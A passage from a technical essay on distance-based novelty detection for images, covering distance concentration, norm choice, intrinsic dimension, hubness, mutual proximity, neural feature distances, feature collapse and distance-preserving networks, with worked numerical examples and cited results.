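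There is some evidence that fitting a metric to quick visual judgements makes it worse at telling categories apart. After training on their generated images, Fu and colleagues' models agreed less well with people on THINGS, a dataset about which kinds of object belong together. They suggest that people judging at a glance go by appearance more than by category. This matters for novelty detection because in many benchmarks the novel images are those from new categories. Still, when Fu and colleagues classified images by their nearest neighbours, DreamSim beat the other metrics they tried on one dataset and was competitive on another. People also preferred the neighbours it found in a collection of sketches, cartoons and other renditions to those found by four other metrics. Its neighbours can therefore still be useful, but how much the loss on THINGS would harm a novelty detector is an open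 question.

A less obvious problem is that most of the judgements record only which of two images is closer to a given reference, not how far away either one is. Suppose a metric multiplied all its distances from one particular reference by ten. Its agreement with people would stay the same, because both distances in each comparison would grow together. But its novelty scores would change greatly, and a detector compares distances from many different references with one threshold. The just-noticeable-difference test catches some of this because it ranks pairs from many originals in a single list, but it covers only small changes. A more direct check, which needs no human judgements, is to compute the neighbour distances of held-out familiar images and see whether some kinds, such as cluttered scenes, score systematically higher than others.

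## What happens to distances in high dimensions

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, and many networks turn an image into a feature vector of 2,048. Some of our intuitions about distance, which come from two or three dimensions, fail for lists this long. The best-known failure is *distance concentration*, in which a point's distances to all the others can become nearly equal as the number of dimensions grows.

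### The concentration theorem

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved a very general version of this. Take a fixed number $n$ of data points, drawn independently from one distribution, and a query drawn independently of them. Let $D_N$ be the distance from the query to a data point when there are $N$ coordinates. If, for some constant power $q>0$,

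$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{D_N^{\,q}}{E[D_N^{\,q}]}\right)=0,$$

then for every $\varepsilon>0$, the probability that the farthest data point is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times as far away as the nearest one tends to 1. In other words, if the distances vary less and less relative to their average, the nearest and farthest points end up almost equally distant. The proof assumes nothing about how the distance works, so changing the metric is no escape unless the change breaks the condition.

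Independent, identically distributed coordinates with finite moments meet the condition. So does an example from Beyer and colleagues in which all the coordinates are correlated and their variances keep growing. The condition fails if every coordinate is a copy of the first, because the points then lie on a line however many coordinates they have.

The theorem doesn't give the rate at which distances become similar as dimensions are added, but a simulation of a million uniformly distributed points gives an indication. In one dimension, the farthest point was on the order of ten million times as far from a query as the nearest. In ten dimensions, this ratio was six orders of magnitude smaller, and in twenty it was only 4. Points on a flat plane in a 100-dimensional space had the same ratio as two-dimensional data.

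### A Gaussian example

Let $x$ and $y$ be independent points with 2,048 standard normal coordinates each. The difference in each coordinate has variance 2, so the squared distance has mean $2\times2048=4096$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{8\times2048}=128$. The distance is therefore about 64, with a standard deviation of about $128/(2\times64)=1$.

Moving $x$ by 8 standard deviations along one coordinate makes it novel. A normal variable is that far from its mean only about once in $10^{15}$ draws, so anyone who looked at that coordinate would notice. But the expected squared distance rises by only 64, to 4,160, and the typical distance rises from 64 to 64.5, which is half a standard deviation of the distance. A score based on the distance to one random reference would have an AUROC of about 64%. Using the distance to the mean of all references removes the randomness of the single reference,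 but raises the AUROC to only about 76%.

If $x$ instead moves by one standard deviation in every coordinate, the typical distance rises to 78, which is 14 standard deviations above normal. Any distance-based detector would catch this, even though no single coordinate looks odd. A move of 0.18 standard deviations in every coordinate has the same length as the 8-standard-deviation move in one coordinate, so both have the same effect on the typical Euclidean distance.

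### Changing the norm

Euclidean distance is the case $p=2$ of a family of distances,

$$d_p(x,y)=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}|x_i-y_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

and Manhattan distance is the case $p=1$. Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim (2001), in *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space*, asked how the choice of $p$ affects concentration. They found that the gap between the farthest and nearest distances scales as $N^{1/p-1/2}$. It grows like $\sqrt N$ for Manhattan distance, levels off for Euclidean distance, and shrinks to zero for $p\ge3$.

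They also studied the *relative contrast*, which is this gap divided by the nearest distance. For uniformly distributed data, it is proportional to $1/\sqrt N$ for every norm, with a prefactor of $1/\sqrt{2p+1}$. Manhattan distance therefore has 29% more relative contrast than Euclidean distance, the same gain as deleting two fifths of the coordinates. Values of $p$ below 1 increase the contrast further, but never to more than $\sqrt5$ (about 2.2) times the Euclidean value.

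Small $p$ worked better in their experiments. On artificial data with six clusters in twenty dimensions, a standard clustering algorithm put 99% of points in the right cluster with $p=0.3$ and 89% with $p=2$. On most of their real datasets, a point's neighbours belonged to its own class more often when $p$ was small.

Later work weakened the case for small $p$. Mirkes, Allohibi and Gorban (2020), in *Fractional norms and quasinorms do not help to overcome the curse of dimensionality*, ran nearest-neighbour classifiers on 37 two-class problems. Small $p$ gave more relative contrast, but the accuracies for $p=2$, 1 and 0.5 did not differ significantly. Tyukin, Grechuk and colleagues (2025), in *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate*, proved that for a broad class of distributions, including the uniform one that Aggarwal and colleagues analysed, distances concentrate exponentially fast in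 $N$, and no choice of $p$ can bring the rate arbitrarily close to zero. Exceptions require coordinates with a lot of probability near zero.

I think much of the confusion comes from relative contrast itself, which can change without any change in the neighbours.

Squaring every distance changes a ratio of 4 between farthest and nearest to 16, but it doesn't change the order of the neighbours, and squaring the threshold too gives the same decisions. The root $1/p$ in the formula for $d_p$ also rescales distances without changing their order. Without it, the factor for uniform data becomes $p/\sqrt{2p+1}$, which rises with $p$, so Euclidean distance then has more contrast than Manhattan distance.

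A novelty detector works if novel inputs score higher than familiar ones by more than the random spread in scores. The ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest doesn't measure this. Scores of 64 and 78, for example, are easy to separate if the spread is small.

### When extra dimensions help

In the Gaussian example, a displacement of length $\delta$ raises the typical distance by about $\delta^2/(2\sqrt{2N})$ as long as the rise is small, while the spread of distances stays near 1. If each new coordinate adds a similar amount to $\delta^2$, then $\delta^2$ grows in proportion to $N$ and novelty becomes easier to detect. If the displacement is confined to a few fixed coordinates, each further coordinate adds only noise and the rise shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$.

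Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012), in *A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data*, treat concentration and irrelevant attributes as separate problems, though people often call both the "curse of dimensionality". Their tutorial of the same year, *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, illustrates the difference with the local outlier factor. They placed an outlier two standard deviations from the mean in some of 100 coordinates, gave it ordinary random values in the rest, and varied the number of relevant coordinates.

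In Zimek and colleagues' Gaussian data, the squared distance between two ordinary points is about 200, with a standard deviation of 28. Each relevant coordinate adds 3 when one of the points is an outlier. With ten relevant coordinates, the outlier's squared distance is about 230, only about one standard deviation above the ordinary value. With all 100 relevant, it is about 500, more than ten standard deviations above. They conclude that irrelevant attributes can hide an outlier, and that concentration by itself is not the main problem.

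Outlier scores may rank points well even when their values are hard to interpret. In high dimensions, a small change in a distance cut-off can change the result from no neighbours to the whole dataset. Setting the threshold at a percentile of the scores on held-out familiar data avoids having to guess a cut-off.

### Intrinsic dimension

The usual reply to the concentration theorem is that real images have far fewer than $N$ independent directions. For Gaussian data with variances $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_N$ along its main axes, the relative spread of the squared distance is $\sqrt{2/N_{\text{eff}}}$, where

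$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

With equal variances, $N_{\text{eff}}$ equals $N$. In another of Beyer and colleagues' examples, the $i$-th coordinate has variance $1/i$. The theorem still applies, but distances concentrate slowly because 2,048 such coordinates have an $N_{\text{eff}}$ of only about 41.

This formula assumes that the data fill a straight-sided cloud, whereas a rotating object traces a curve through pixel space. The intrinsic dimension $m$ allows for curvature by looking only at small neighbourhoods. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated it from neighbour distances. The number of points within a radius $r$ grows roughly as $r^m$, so when $m$ is large, a point's successive neighbours lie at almost the same distance. With $r_j(x)$ as the distance from $x$ to its $j$-th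 neighbour, the local estimate is

$$\hat m_k(x)=\frac{k-1}{\ln\dfrac{r_k(x)}{r_1(x)}+\ln\dfrac{r_k(x)}{r_2(x)}+\dots+\ln\dfrac{r_k(x)}{r_{k-1}(x)}}.$$

Three neighbours at distances 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 give an estimated local intrinsic dimension of 1.6, while neighbours at 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 give about 13. To get one number for a dataset, Pope and colleagues average the inverses of the local estimates and invert the result.

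| Dataset | Estimate with $k=3$ | Estimate with $k=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 7 | 13 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 9 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 11 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 13 | 26 |
| MS-COCO (everyday scenes) | 22 | 36 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 26 | 43 |

An ImageNet image in this experiment has 150,528 pixel values, so even the highest estimate is thousands of times smaller. The order of magnitude matters more here than the exact estimates, which roughly double between $k=3$ and $k=20$ for several datasets.

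Pope and colleagues checked the method on an image generator whose output depends on 128 numbers. They fixed all but ten of these, so the true dimension could be at most ten, and the estimates settled around ten. This is reassuring, although ten is well below the estimates for ImageNet.

Other definitions of dimension can give very different answers. Mirkes and colleagues applied five estimators to the Gisette dataset, which has 5,000 attributes, and got values from about 2 to 1,465. The highest value counts directions with above-average variance across the whole dataset, and the lowest is a fractal dimension, based on how many small boxes contain data. Neighbour-based estimates are more suitable here because the radius law (the earlier formula for $r_k$) also describes neighbour distances.

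More recent work has measured the feature vectors of large pretrained networks as well as images. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) found that local intrinsic dimension alone did not explain how well Mahalanobis detectors worked. Performance was much more closely related to the product of local intrinsic dimension and a measure of how quickly the variance within classes falls off from one direction to the next. Detection tended to be better when this product was lower.

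### How much data coverage takes

A low intrinsic dimension makes the theorem's effect on nearest neighbours less severe, but covering even 20 or 40 dimensions takes a lot of data. By the radius law, halving the typical neighbour distance takes $2^m$ times as much data. At $m=20$ this is 1,048,576 times as much, so CIFAR-10 would need about 52 billion training images instead of 50,000. A tenfold increase, to 500,000 images, would shorten the distance by only 11%.

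The uncertainty in $m$ changes the factor greatly. Estimates of $m$ for CIFAR-10 range from 13 to 26, which gives factors from about 8,000 to 67 million. ImageNet's upper estimate of 43 gives a factor of nearly nine trillion.

The number of pixels, however, may matter little. Pope and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish two dog breeds in generated pictures. The classifiers needed more training examples to reach the same accuracy when the pictures were generated from more free numbers, but resizing the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels across made almost no difference. This experiment concerns classifiers, but its result agrees with the radius law, which depends on $m$ and not $N$.

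Poor coverage makes novelty harder to detect because ordinary variation accounts for most of the distance to the closest reference. In the earlier example of a dark square, a small defect changed the picture by 10 units of pixel distance, and moving the square by half its width changed it by 50. If the closest reference has its square in that other position, the defect raises the distance only from 50 to $\sqrt{50^2+10^2}\approx51$, or 2%. If the references were twice as close, the defect would raise the distance from 25 to 27, or 8%. Halving the distance in this way takes about a million times as many pictures if they vary in twenty independent ways. With a metric that ignores five of those ways, it takes about 33,000 times as many, so choosing a better metric can help far more than collecting data.

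### Hubs

High dimensions also make some reference points appear in far more lists of $k$ nearest neighbours than others. The average number of lists a point appears in is always $k$, since every point has $k$ neighbours. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) showed that as dimension rises, a few points, called *hubs*, appear in very many lists, while *antihubs* appear in few or none.

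They measured this by skewness, which is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive for one with a long upper tail. For 10,000 uniformly distributed points and $k=5$, the skewness of the counts was 0.12 in three dimensions, 1.5 in twenty and 5.4 in a hundred. For Gaussian data it reached 19 in a hundred dimensions. Most of the 50 real datasets also had positive skewness, but dimension had a weaker effect than in the artificial data, which they relate to the lower intrinsic dimension of real data. *On the Behavior of Intrinsically High-Dimensional Spaces* (2018) later gave a closed formula for a point's count in finite high-dimensional spaces.

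The earlier Gaussian example can show how hubs arise. The vectors there have an average length of about 45, with a standard deviation of 0.7. A reference whose length is two standard deviations below average lies about 63 from a typical other point, instead of 64. This small difference matters because nearest neighbours come from the extreme lower tail of the distances. With 10,000 points and $k=5$, such a reference is among the five nearest neighbours of roughly 40 other points, while a reference of average length is among those of fewer than one.

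A hub in the reference set is also close to novel inputs, so it lowers their scores and can hide them. Familiar inputs that are far from everything get high scores and cause false alarms. Dividing each vector by its length removes the cause of hubs in the Gaussian example, and Radovanović and colleagues saw no hubs there when they used cosine distance. They don't expect the same result on most practical data.

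### Mutual proximity

Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues (2012), in *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space*, proposed a correction called *mutual proximity*. It replaces the distance between $x$ and $y$ with the probability that both points would find this distance short by their own standards. Let $X$ be the distance from $x$ to a random other point, and $Y$ the distance from $y$ to one. Then

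$$\text{MP}(x,y)=P\big(X>d(x,y)\ \text{and}\ Y>d(x,y)\big),$$

and $1-\text{MP}$ to the nearest reference can serve as a novelty score.

Suppose an input is at distance 50 from its nearest reference, and its distances to all references have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. If these distances are roughly normal, 97.7% of them exceed 50. If the reference's own distances have the same mean and standard deviation, and we treat the two sets of distances as independent, the mutual proximity is $0.977^2=0.955$ and the novelty score is 0.045. If the reference is instead a hub whose distances average 55, only 69% of them exceed 50, and the score rises to 0.32. The score is higher because a hub is close to almost every point, so being close to one is weaker evidence that an input is familiar.

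The correction needs a mean and a standard deviation for every reference, which a program can compute once and store. It also needs them for each new input, which requires computing the input's distance to all the references or at least a sample of them.

In *Using mutual proximity for novelty detection in audio music similarity*, Flexer and Schnitzer tested this on 1,000 thirty-second music clips from ten genres. They summarised each clip's sound spectrum as a Gaussian distribution and compared clips by a symmetric form of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Each genre was treated as novel in turn, while the other nine supplied the reference clips and the familiar test clips. The competing method divided a test clip's distance to its nearest reference by that reference's distance to its own nearest neighbour, which is similar to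 the local outlier factor with $k=1$.

At one threshold, mutual proximity rejected 93% of novel songs and wrongly rejected 54% of familiar ones. The ratio method, set to reject a similar 92% of novel songs, wrongly rejected 64% of familiar ones. Mutual proximity was also better at every other setting, but a detector that rejects half of familiar songs has little practical use. Flexer and Schnitzer also do not establish whether weakening the hubs caused the improvement. They did not compare mutual proximity with the plain $k$-th neighbour distance, so we can't tell from this experiment whether it would improve the usual score for images.

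## Distances between neural network features

An image classifier works in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, and the last layer turns a feature vector into one score per category. If $h(x)$ is the feature vector of image $x$ at some chosen layer, then

$$d_h(x,y)=\lVert h(x)-h(y)\rVert$$

is a distance between images, and the $k$-th neighbour rule works on it just as it does on pixels.

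Feature distance can work better than pixel distance because training reduces the effect of some of the variation that makes pixel distance fail. To do well, a classifier must give a dog nearly the same scores wherever it appears in the picture and however it is lit, so position and lighting tend to affect the network's later layers less than they affect the pixels. *Quantifying Statistical Significance of Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection via Selective Inference* (2025) describes feature extraction as crucial for detecting anomalies in complex data such as images.

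Two different images can have the same feature vector and therefore a distance of zero under $d_h$. This is the method's main weakness, and it means that $d_h$ is not strictly a metric. The builder of a detector also has to choose the network, how to train it, which layer to use, and whether to normalise the vectors. Published results vary by tens of percentage points with these choices.

### Borrowed features

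Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen (2020), in *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection*, noted that most papers on image anomalies did not compare their methods with nearest neighbours. They took a ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, that had already learned to classify ImageNet. They ran every familiar image through it and stored the feature vectors. If $f_y$ is the feature vector of a new image and $N_k(f_y)$ its $k$ nearest stored vectors, the score is

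$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{f\in N_k(f_y)}\lVert f-f_y\rVert^2,$$

the mean squared distance to those neighbours. The method needs no further training, and it leaves the vectors at their original lengths.

Their main test treats one class at a time as familiar, as Sarafijanovic-Djukic and Davis did for pixel distance, so the AUROC results from the two studies can be compared.

| Dataset | Pixel distance (Sarafijanovic-Djukic and Davis) | ImageNet features (Bergman and colleagues) |
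|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.4% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.6% | 92.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (20 broad categories) | 60.2% | 89.3% |

Features add only three points on the clothing pictures, where pixel distance already worked, and about thirty on the photographs. Some of the gain on photographs comes from ImageNet's labels, which include many kinds of dog, cat, ship and lorry, so the network had already learned to separate categories that counted as novel in the CIFAR-10 test. Results on images less like ImageNet's are a better guide to what pretrained features can do. Bergman and colleagues got 92.2% on objects in aerial photographs, 82.9% on microscope images of blood cells, and 93.9% on 102 kinds of flower with only ten training images per kind.

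If the training set contains some anomalies, the method first scores each training image by its distance to the others and discards the half with the largest distances. This is drastic, but the method needs few images.

The method does much worse when the familiar images come from several classes instead of one. On CIFAR-10, AUROC fell from 92.5% to 71.7%. A likely reason is that a novel class has more chances to resemble a familiar one. For example, lorries are far from cats in the network's features but much closer to cars.

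### Features from the classifier itself

Sun and colleagues applied the idea to classifiers with many categories. Their detector takes its feature vectors from the classifier it is meant to protect, which was trained on the same labelled images that make up the reference set. It takes the vector $\phi(x)$ from the penultimate layer, just before the category scores, and divides it by its length to get $z=\phi(x)/\lVert\phi(x)\rVert$. It then applies the usual $k$-th neighbour rule to $z$, with a threshold set on familiar images.

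The largest experiment used a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet, with 2,048 features and $k=1{,}000$. The novel images came from iNaturalist (wildlife), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures (close-ups of surfaces), and included only categories that ImageNet lacks.

Sun and colleagues trained the network in two ways. The standard way uses cross-entropy, a loss that penalises the network for giving the correct category a low probability. The other is supervised contrastive learning, which works on pairs of images. For an image with normalised vector $z$, the loss is

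$$-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\log\frac{\exp(z\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a}\exp(z\cdot z_a/\tau)},$$

where $P$ contains the other images of the same class in the current batch, $a$ runs over all other images in the batch, and $\tau=0.1$. The loss is small only if images of one class point in nearly the same direction and images of other classes point elsewhere. Because $\tau$ is small, the loss is sensitive to modest differences in angle: an image with cosine similarity 0.9 contributes $e^4$, or about 55 times as much to the sum as one with similarity 0.5.

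The table gives FPR95, with the energy score included for comparison. The energy score, $-\log\sum_c e^{f_c(x)}$, uses only the classifier's category scores $f_c(x)$ and is high when they are all low.

| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score, standard training | 55.72% | 59.26% | 64.92% | 53.72% | 58.41% |
| $k$-th neighbour, standard training | 59.77% | 68.88% | 78.15% | 10.90% | 54.68% |
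| $k$-th neighbour, contrastive training | 30.18% | 48.99% | 59.15% | 15.55% | 38.47% |

(The published average for the neighbour method with standard training is slightly off. The four figures average 54.4%.)

With standard training, the neighbour distance beats the energy score on average only because of the textures. On the other three collections, it accepts 69% of novel images, against 60% for the energy score. Its average AUROC is also lower, at 84.4% against 86.2%. A close-up of bark or cloth contains no object, so it may lie far from every class. A photograph of a street or kitchen often contains things that ImageNet has labels for, which could bring its features close to familiar ones.

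Contrastive training lowered the average by 16 points and raised the classifier's accuracy from 75.1% to 79.1%. On CIFAR-10, it cut FPR95 from 29.2% to 11.1%, but the contrastive network trained for 500 passes through the data and the standard one for 100, so the loss may not account for all of the improvement. The same contrastive network accepted 38.8% of images from CIFAR-100, which are closer to its training data than images from most of the other test sets.

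The architecture changes which images a detector catches. Sun and colleagues applied the same neighbour rule to a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and lets each patch draw information from the others. Fine-tuned on ImageNet with ordinary cross-entropy, the transformer had an average FPR95 of 38.0%, almost the same as the contrastive ResNet. It did much better than the standard ResNet on iNaturalist images, wrongly accepting 7.3% of them compared with 59.8%, but worse on textures, where it accepted 39.9% compared with 10.9%.

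### The length of a feature vector

Without normalisation, the contrastive ImageNet detector did slightly worse than guessing. Sun and colleagues report that dividing feature vectors by their length lowered FPR95 by 61.05 points, to 38.47%. The unnormalised detector must therefore have accepted about 99.5% of novel images, whereas random scores would accept 95%.

Sun and colleagues explain this by the lengths of the vectors, which tend to be greater for familiar images than for novel ones. If $\theta$ is the angle between $u$ and $v$, then

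$$\lVert u-v\rVert^2=\lVert u\rVert^2+\lVert v\rVert^2-2\lVert u\rVert\lVert v\rVert\cos\theta,$$

so two long vectors can be far apart even if they point in similar directions. Suppose the references have length 10. A familiar image, also of length 10, has a cosine of 0.6 with its nearest reference, so its distance is 8.9. A novel image of length 5 has a cosine of only 0.5, but its distance is 8.7, and the detector rates it as less novel. After normalisation the distances are 0.89 and 1.00, which is the right order.

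The Euclidean distance between two normalised feature vectors equals $\sqrt{2-2\cos\theta}$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so it gives the same nearest neighbours as cosine distance. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses cosine distance because the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose network, carry meaning in their direction.

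The 61-point gain comes from one contrastively trained model. The contrastive loss compares only the directions of vectors, so their lengths may have varied in unhelpful ways during training. Bergman and colleagues got good results from unnormalised vectors, and evidence conflicts on whether length itself helps to detect novelty.

Novel images sometimes produce very large values in a few coordinates, which can also distort the distance. A method called ReAct caps these values. Adding it to the contrastive ImageNet detector lowered FPR95 from 38.5% to 26.5%.

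### Which layer

Early layers of a network respond to edges, colours and textures, and later ones to whole objects. Most detectors that score whole images use the penultimate layer. Contrastive training adds a projection head, a small extra part after that layer that compresses the features to 128 numbers for the loss. Sun and colleagues got better results from the 2,048 penultimate features than from these 128 on all four sets of novel images, probably because the projection discards information.

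Detecting small defects also requires features from earlier layers. *PANDA* (2020) describes a method that gives every pixel its own feature vector by joining the outputs of the first three blocks of a ResNet. The early blocks give fine detail and the later ones give context. A crack in a weld may show up clearly in these local vectors but not in a single vector for the whole picture.

*Far Away in the Deep Space* (Galesso, Argus and Brox, 2022) compared layers for finding strange objects in driving scenes, with a separate neighbour distance for each location in the image. In both convolutional networks, the third of four stages worked best. In the transformers, vectors from inside the attention mechanism, which relates image patches to each other, worked much better than the outputs of whole blocks.

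The choice of network mattered even more. On a benchmark of road photographs, Galesso and colleagues measured an average precision of 27.8% with a ResNet-50 and 79.5% with a small vision transformer. Average precision is high if most of the highest-scoring pixels belong to strange objects. Both networks started from ImageNet weights, though the parts that turn features into a labelled map also differed. Galesso and colleagues attribute some of the advantage to the transformer's multiple attention heads, which process separate groups of features in parallel. They were able to improve convolutional networks by copying this structure.

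### Feature collapse

A classifier trained to separate ripe tomatoes from green ones might learn to use only redness. It would then give a red ball the same features as a ripe tomato. The ball's distance to the reference set would be small for any $k$, and neither a different metric on these features nor a larger reference set would help, because the features contain no information about shape.

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) describes *feature collapse*, in which a network that discards much of its input maps novel inputs onto familiar features. Training for classification encourages this because the loss depends only on how well the network tells the training categories apart.

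Reducing an image to features inevitably loses some information. A linear map from 150,528 pixel values to 2,048 features leaves at least 148,480 independent directions in which an image can change without affecting the features. Real networks aren't linear, but the same count applies to very small changes around any one image. Some of this loss is useful, because a detector should ignore differences such as a slight change of brightness. But the network wasn't trained on the novel inputs, so it may also discard differences that distinguish them from the training data.

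*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) gives a way to rule out collapse for a given test set. A novel image with exactly the same features as a familiar one must have the same estimated density, so if the densities of the familiar and novel images do not overlap at all, no collapse has occurred. In the paper's example, the densities overlapped for an ordinary network and separated when its features were constrained. Overlap alone does not prove collapse, since two different feature vectors can have equal density.

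The training loss can make feature collapse worse. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) identifies two types of collapse under LogitNorm, a loss meant to reduce overconfidence, and proposes a modified loss to avoid them.

### Networks that preserve input distances

One proposed cure is to stop the network from moving different inputs too close together. For suitable constants $L_1$ and $L_2$, the features should satisfy

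$$L_1\lVert x-y\rVert\ \le\ \lVert h(x)-h(y)\rVert\ \le\ L_2\lVert x-y\rVert .$$

The lower bound rules out collapse, and the upper bound keeps a small change in the input from causing a large change in the features.

SNGP, introduced by Liu and colleagues in 2020, does this with residual blocks, layers that add a correction $g$ to their own input, so that $h(x)=x+g(x)$. If $g$ never stretches a distance by more than a factor $\alpha<1$, the triangle inequality gives

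$$(1-\alpha)\lVert x-y\rVert\ \le\ \lVert h(x)-h(y)\rVert\ \le\ (1+\alpha)\lVert x-y\rVert .$$

For $B$ blocks in a row, the bounds are $(1-\alpha)^B$ and $(1+\alpha)^B$. To keep $\alpha$ small, SNGP uses *spectral normalisation*. During training, the program estimates each weight matrix's largest singular value (the most the matrix can stretch any vector) and scales the matrix down if this value exceeds a limit $\gamma$. SNGP also replaces the usual final layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

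The limit is hard to set. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) explains that a small $\gamma$ keeps each block close to copying its input, which restricts what the network can learn, while a large $\gamma$ may not preserve distances. With ten blocks and $\alpha=0.5$, the bounds are about 0.001 and 58, so two pairs of images with the same pixel distance could have feature distances that differ by a factor of up to 59,000. With $\alpha=0.1$, the bounds are 0.35 and 2.6, and the factor is at most 7.4.

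A tight guarantee also has a drawback, because the distance it preserves is pixel distance. In the earlier picture of a dark square, a small defect had a pixel distance of 10 and a mild brightening had a distance of 100. With $\alpha=0.1$, the defect can move the features by at most 26, while the brightening must move them by at least 35. The brightening therefore always causes the larger change in the features, whatever the training data contain. With $\alpha=0.5$, the network can learn features that change more for the defect, but the bounds then rule out very little.

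*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), which describes SNGP, says that strictly preserving distances is impossible and probably undesirable, and that feature distance should correspond to a meaningful distance between the data. But the spectral normalisation used in SNGP works with Euclidean distance on the inputs, and Postels and colleagues note that it is difficult to choose a suitable distance for high-dimensional data.

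A residual block adds its input to its output, so both need the same number of coordinates. This makes distances harder to preserve when a network reduces the number of dimensions, as an image classifier usually does. *Distance Preserving Machine Learning for Uncertainty Aware Accelerator Capacitance Predictions* (2023) points out that the original SNGP work did not explore this case.

These networks detect novel inputs well in practice, but it is less clear that preserved distances are the reason. Postels and colleagues found only a weak correlation between some of the constraints and detection performance. Spectral normalisation also regularises the weights, which can help a network for other reasons. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) tries to separate the effect of regularisation from that of preserved distances by measuring whether the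 closest pairs of inputs keep their order of distance in feature space. For four methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network's features, spectral normalisation raised the correlation between estimated uncertainty and the paper's measure of risk by 0.10 to 0.11, but that gain alone doesn't show which effect was responsible.

Another approach is to use an autoencoder, whose features must keep enough information to rebuild the image but aren't tied to a particular distance. However, autoencoders can also learn to rebuild novel images. One trained only on handwritten 8s, for example, may also reproduce 1s, 3s, 6s and 7s. *Improving Novelty Detection using the Reconstructions of Nearest Neighbours* (Mesarcik, Ranguelova and colleagues, 2021) therefore compares an input with the rebuilt versions of its nearest training examples. Its score is a weighted sum of this pixel difference and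 the distance between the features. This raised AUROC by up to 17% with several familiar classes and up to 8% with one. The pixel part of the score still has the weaknesses of pixel distance.

### Tighter classes

Sun and colleagues credit much of their success to compact classes, which leave more empty space for novel images. But compactness may also remove differences needed to detect those images. Ray (2026) tested this in *Don't Collapse Your Features* with CenterLoss, an extra training penalty on the distance between each feature vector and its class centre.

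On CIFAR-10, CenterLoss raised classification accuracy from 93.1% to 93.4% but lowered the average AUROC for detecting novel images from 94.8% to 93.7%. The novel images were house numbers, CIFAR-100 categories unlike those in CIFAR-10, and random noise. Ray suggests that overly tight clusters reduce the margins between classes and distort the covariance that the detector relies on.

The evidence is weak. The comparison used one training run for each version, and the 1.2-point difference in AUROC between them is not much larger than the 0.85-point spread over five runs of the CenterLoss version. The detector also combined a Mahalanobis distance with two other signals rather than applying a plain neighbour rule. The small network that combined them was trained on data that included house numbers and noise.

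Still, the result is consistent with that of Sun and colleagues, because CenterLoss only pulls each class together, while the contrastive loss also pushes different classes apart. Galesso and colleagues also observed that detection in road scenes tended to peak before training ended and then decline, although they attribute the decline to growing overconfidence. Classification accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing a network for novelty detection.

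### General-purpose features

If training on a few categories causes collapse, features from a more broadly trained network may collapse less. In 2020, such features usually came from a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels. *Sub-Image Anomaly Detection with Deep Pyramid Correspondences* (2020) cites Bergman and colleagues' finding that these features outperform self-supervised ones, which a network learns without human labels. But the self-supervised networks in that comparison had often learned from small sets of familiar images. DINOv2, which learned from 142 million images without labels, and its successor DINOv3 have since become common choices.

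Recent detectors often use these networks without changing their weights. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) uses DINOv2 to turn each of a few normal images into patch vectors, which it stores. It then scores each patch of a new image by its cosine distance to the nearest stored vector, and the scores form a map of where the anomaly is. Inputs optimised to fool a detector can make it less accurate. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) uses the smallest DINOv3 transformer, with 21 million parameters, for industrial inspection on devices with little computing power. Its weights stay fixed, so adding a new product doesn't change the features used for earlier ones.

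Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025), in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, compared several sources of features on the same task. They kept an ImageNet-trained classifier's prediction only if at least $N$ training images lay within a distance $L$ of the new image, which is Knorr and Ng's rule, using features from a separate network. They then plotted accuracy against coverage, the share of predictions kept, for coverage from 10% to 100%. The normalised confidence gain is the area between this curve and the classifier's ordinary accuracy, divided by the largest area possible. It would be 1 if every kept prediction were correct, and it is 0 if filtering leaves accuracy unchanged.

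For a ResNet-101 classifier, the gain was 0.477 with DINOv2 features and 0.195 with features from MobileNet, a small network trained on ImageNet's labels. These are the best values on the images used to tune $N$. On held-out images from ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs of ImageNet's categories, the gains were 0.410 and 0.169. The classifier's ordinary accuracy on ImageNet-V2 was 68.7%, so filtering raised accuracy, averaged over all levels of coverage, to about 82% with DINOv2 and 74% with MobileNet.

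DINOv2 also beat the first version of DINO by 0.04 to 0.07 when both had 768 features. Kazanskii and Kasianov attribute most of this gain to the larger and more varied training data. That is plausible, but the training method and patch size also changed between versions.

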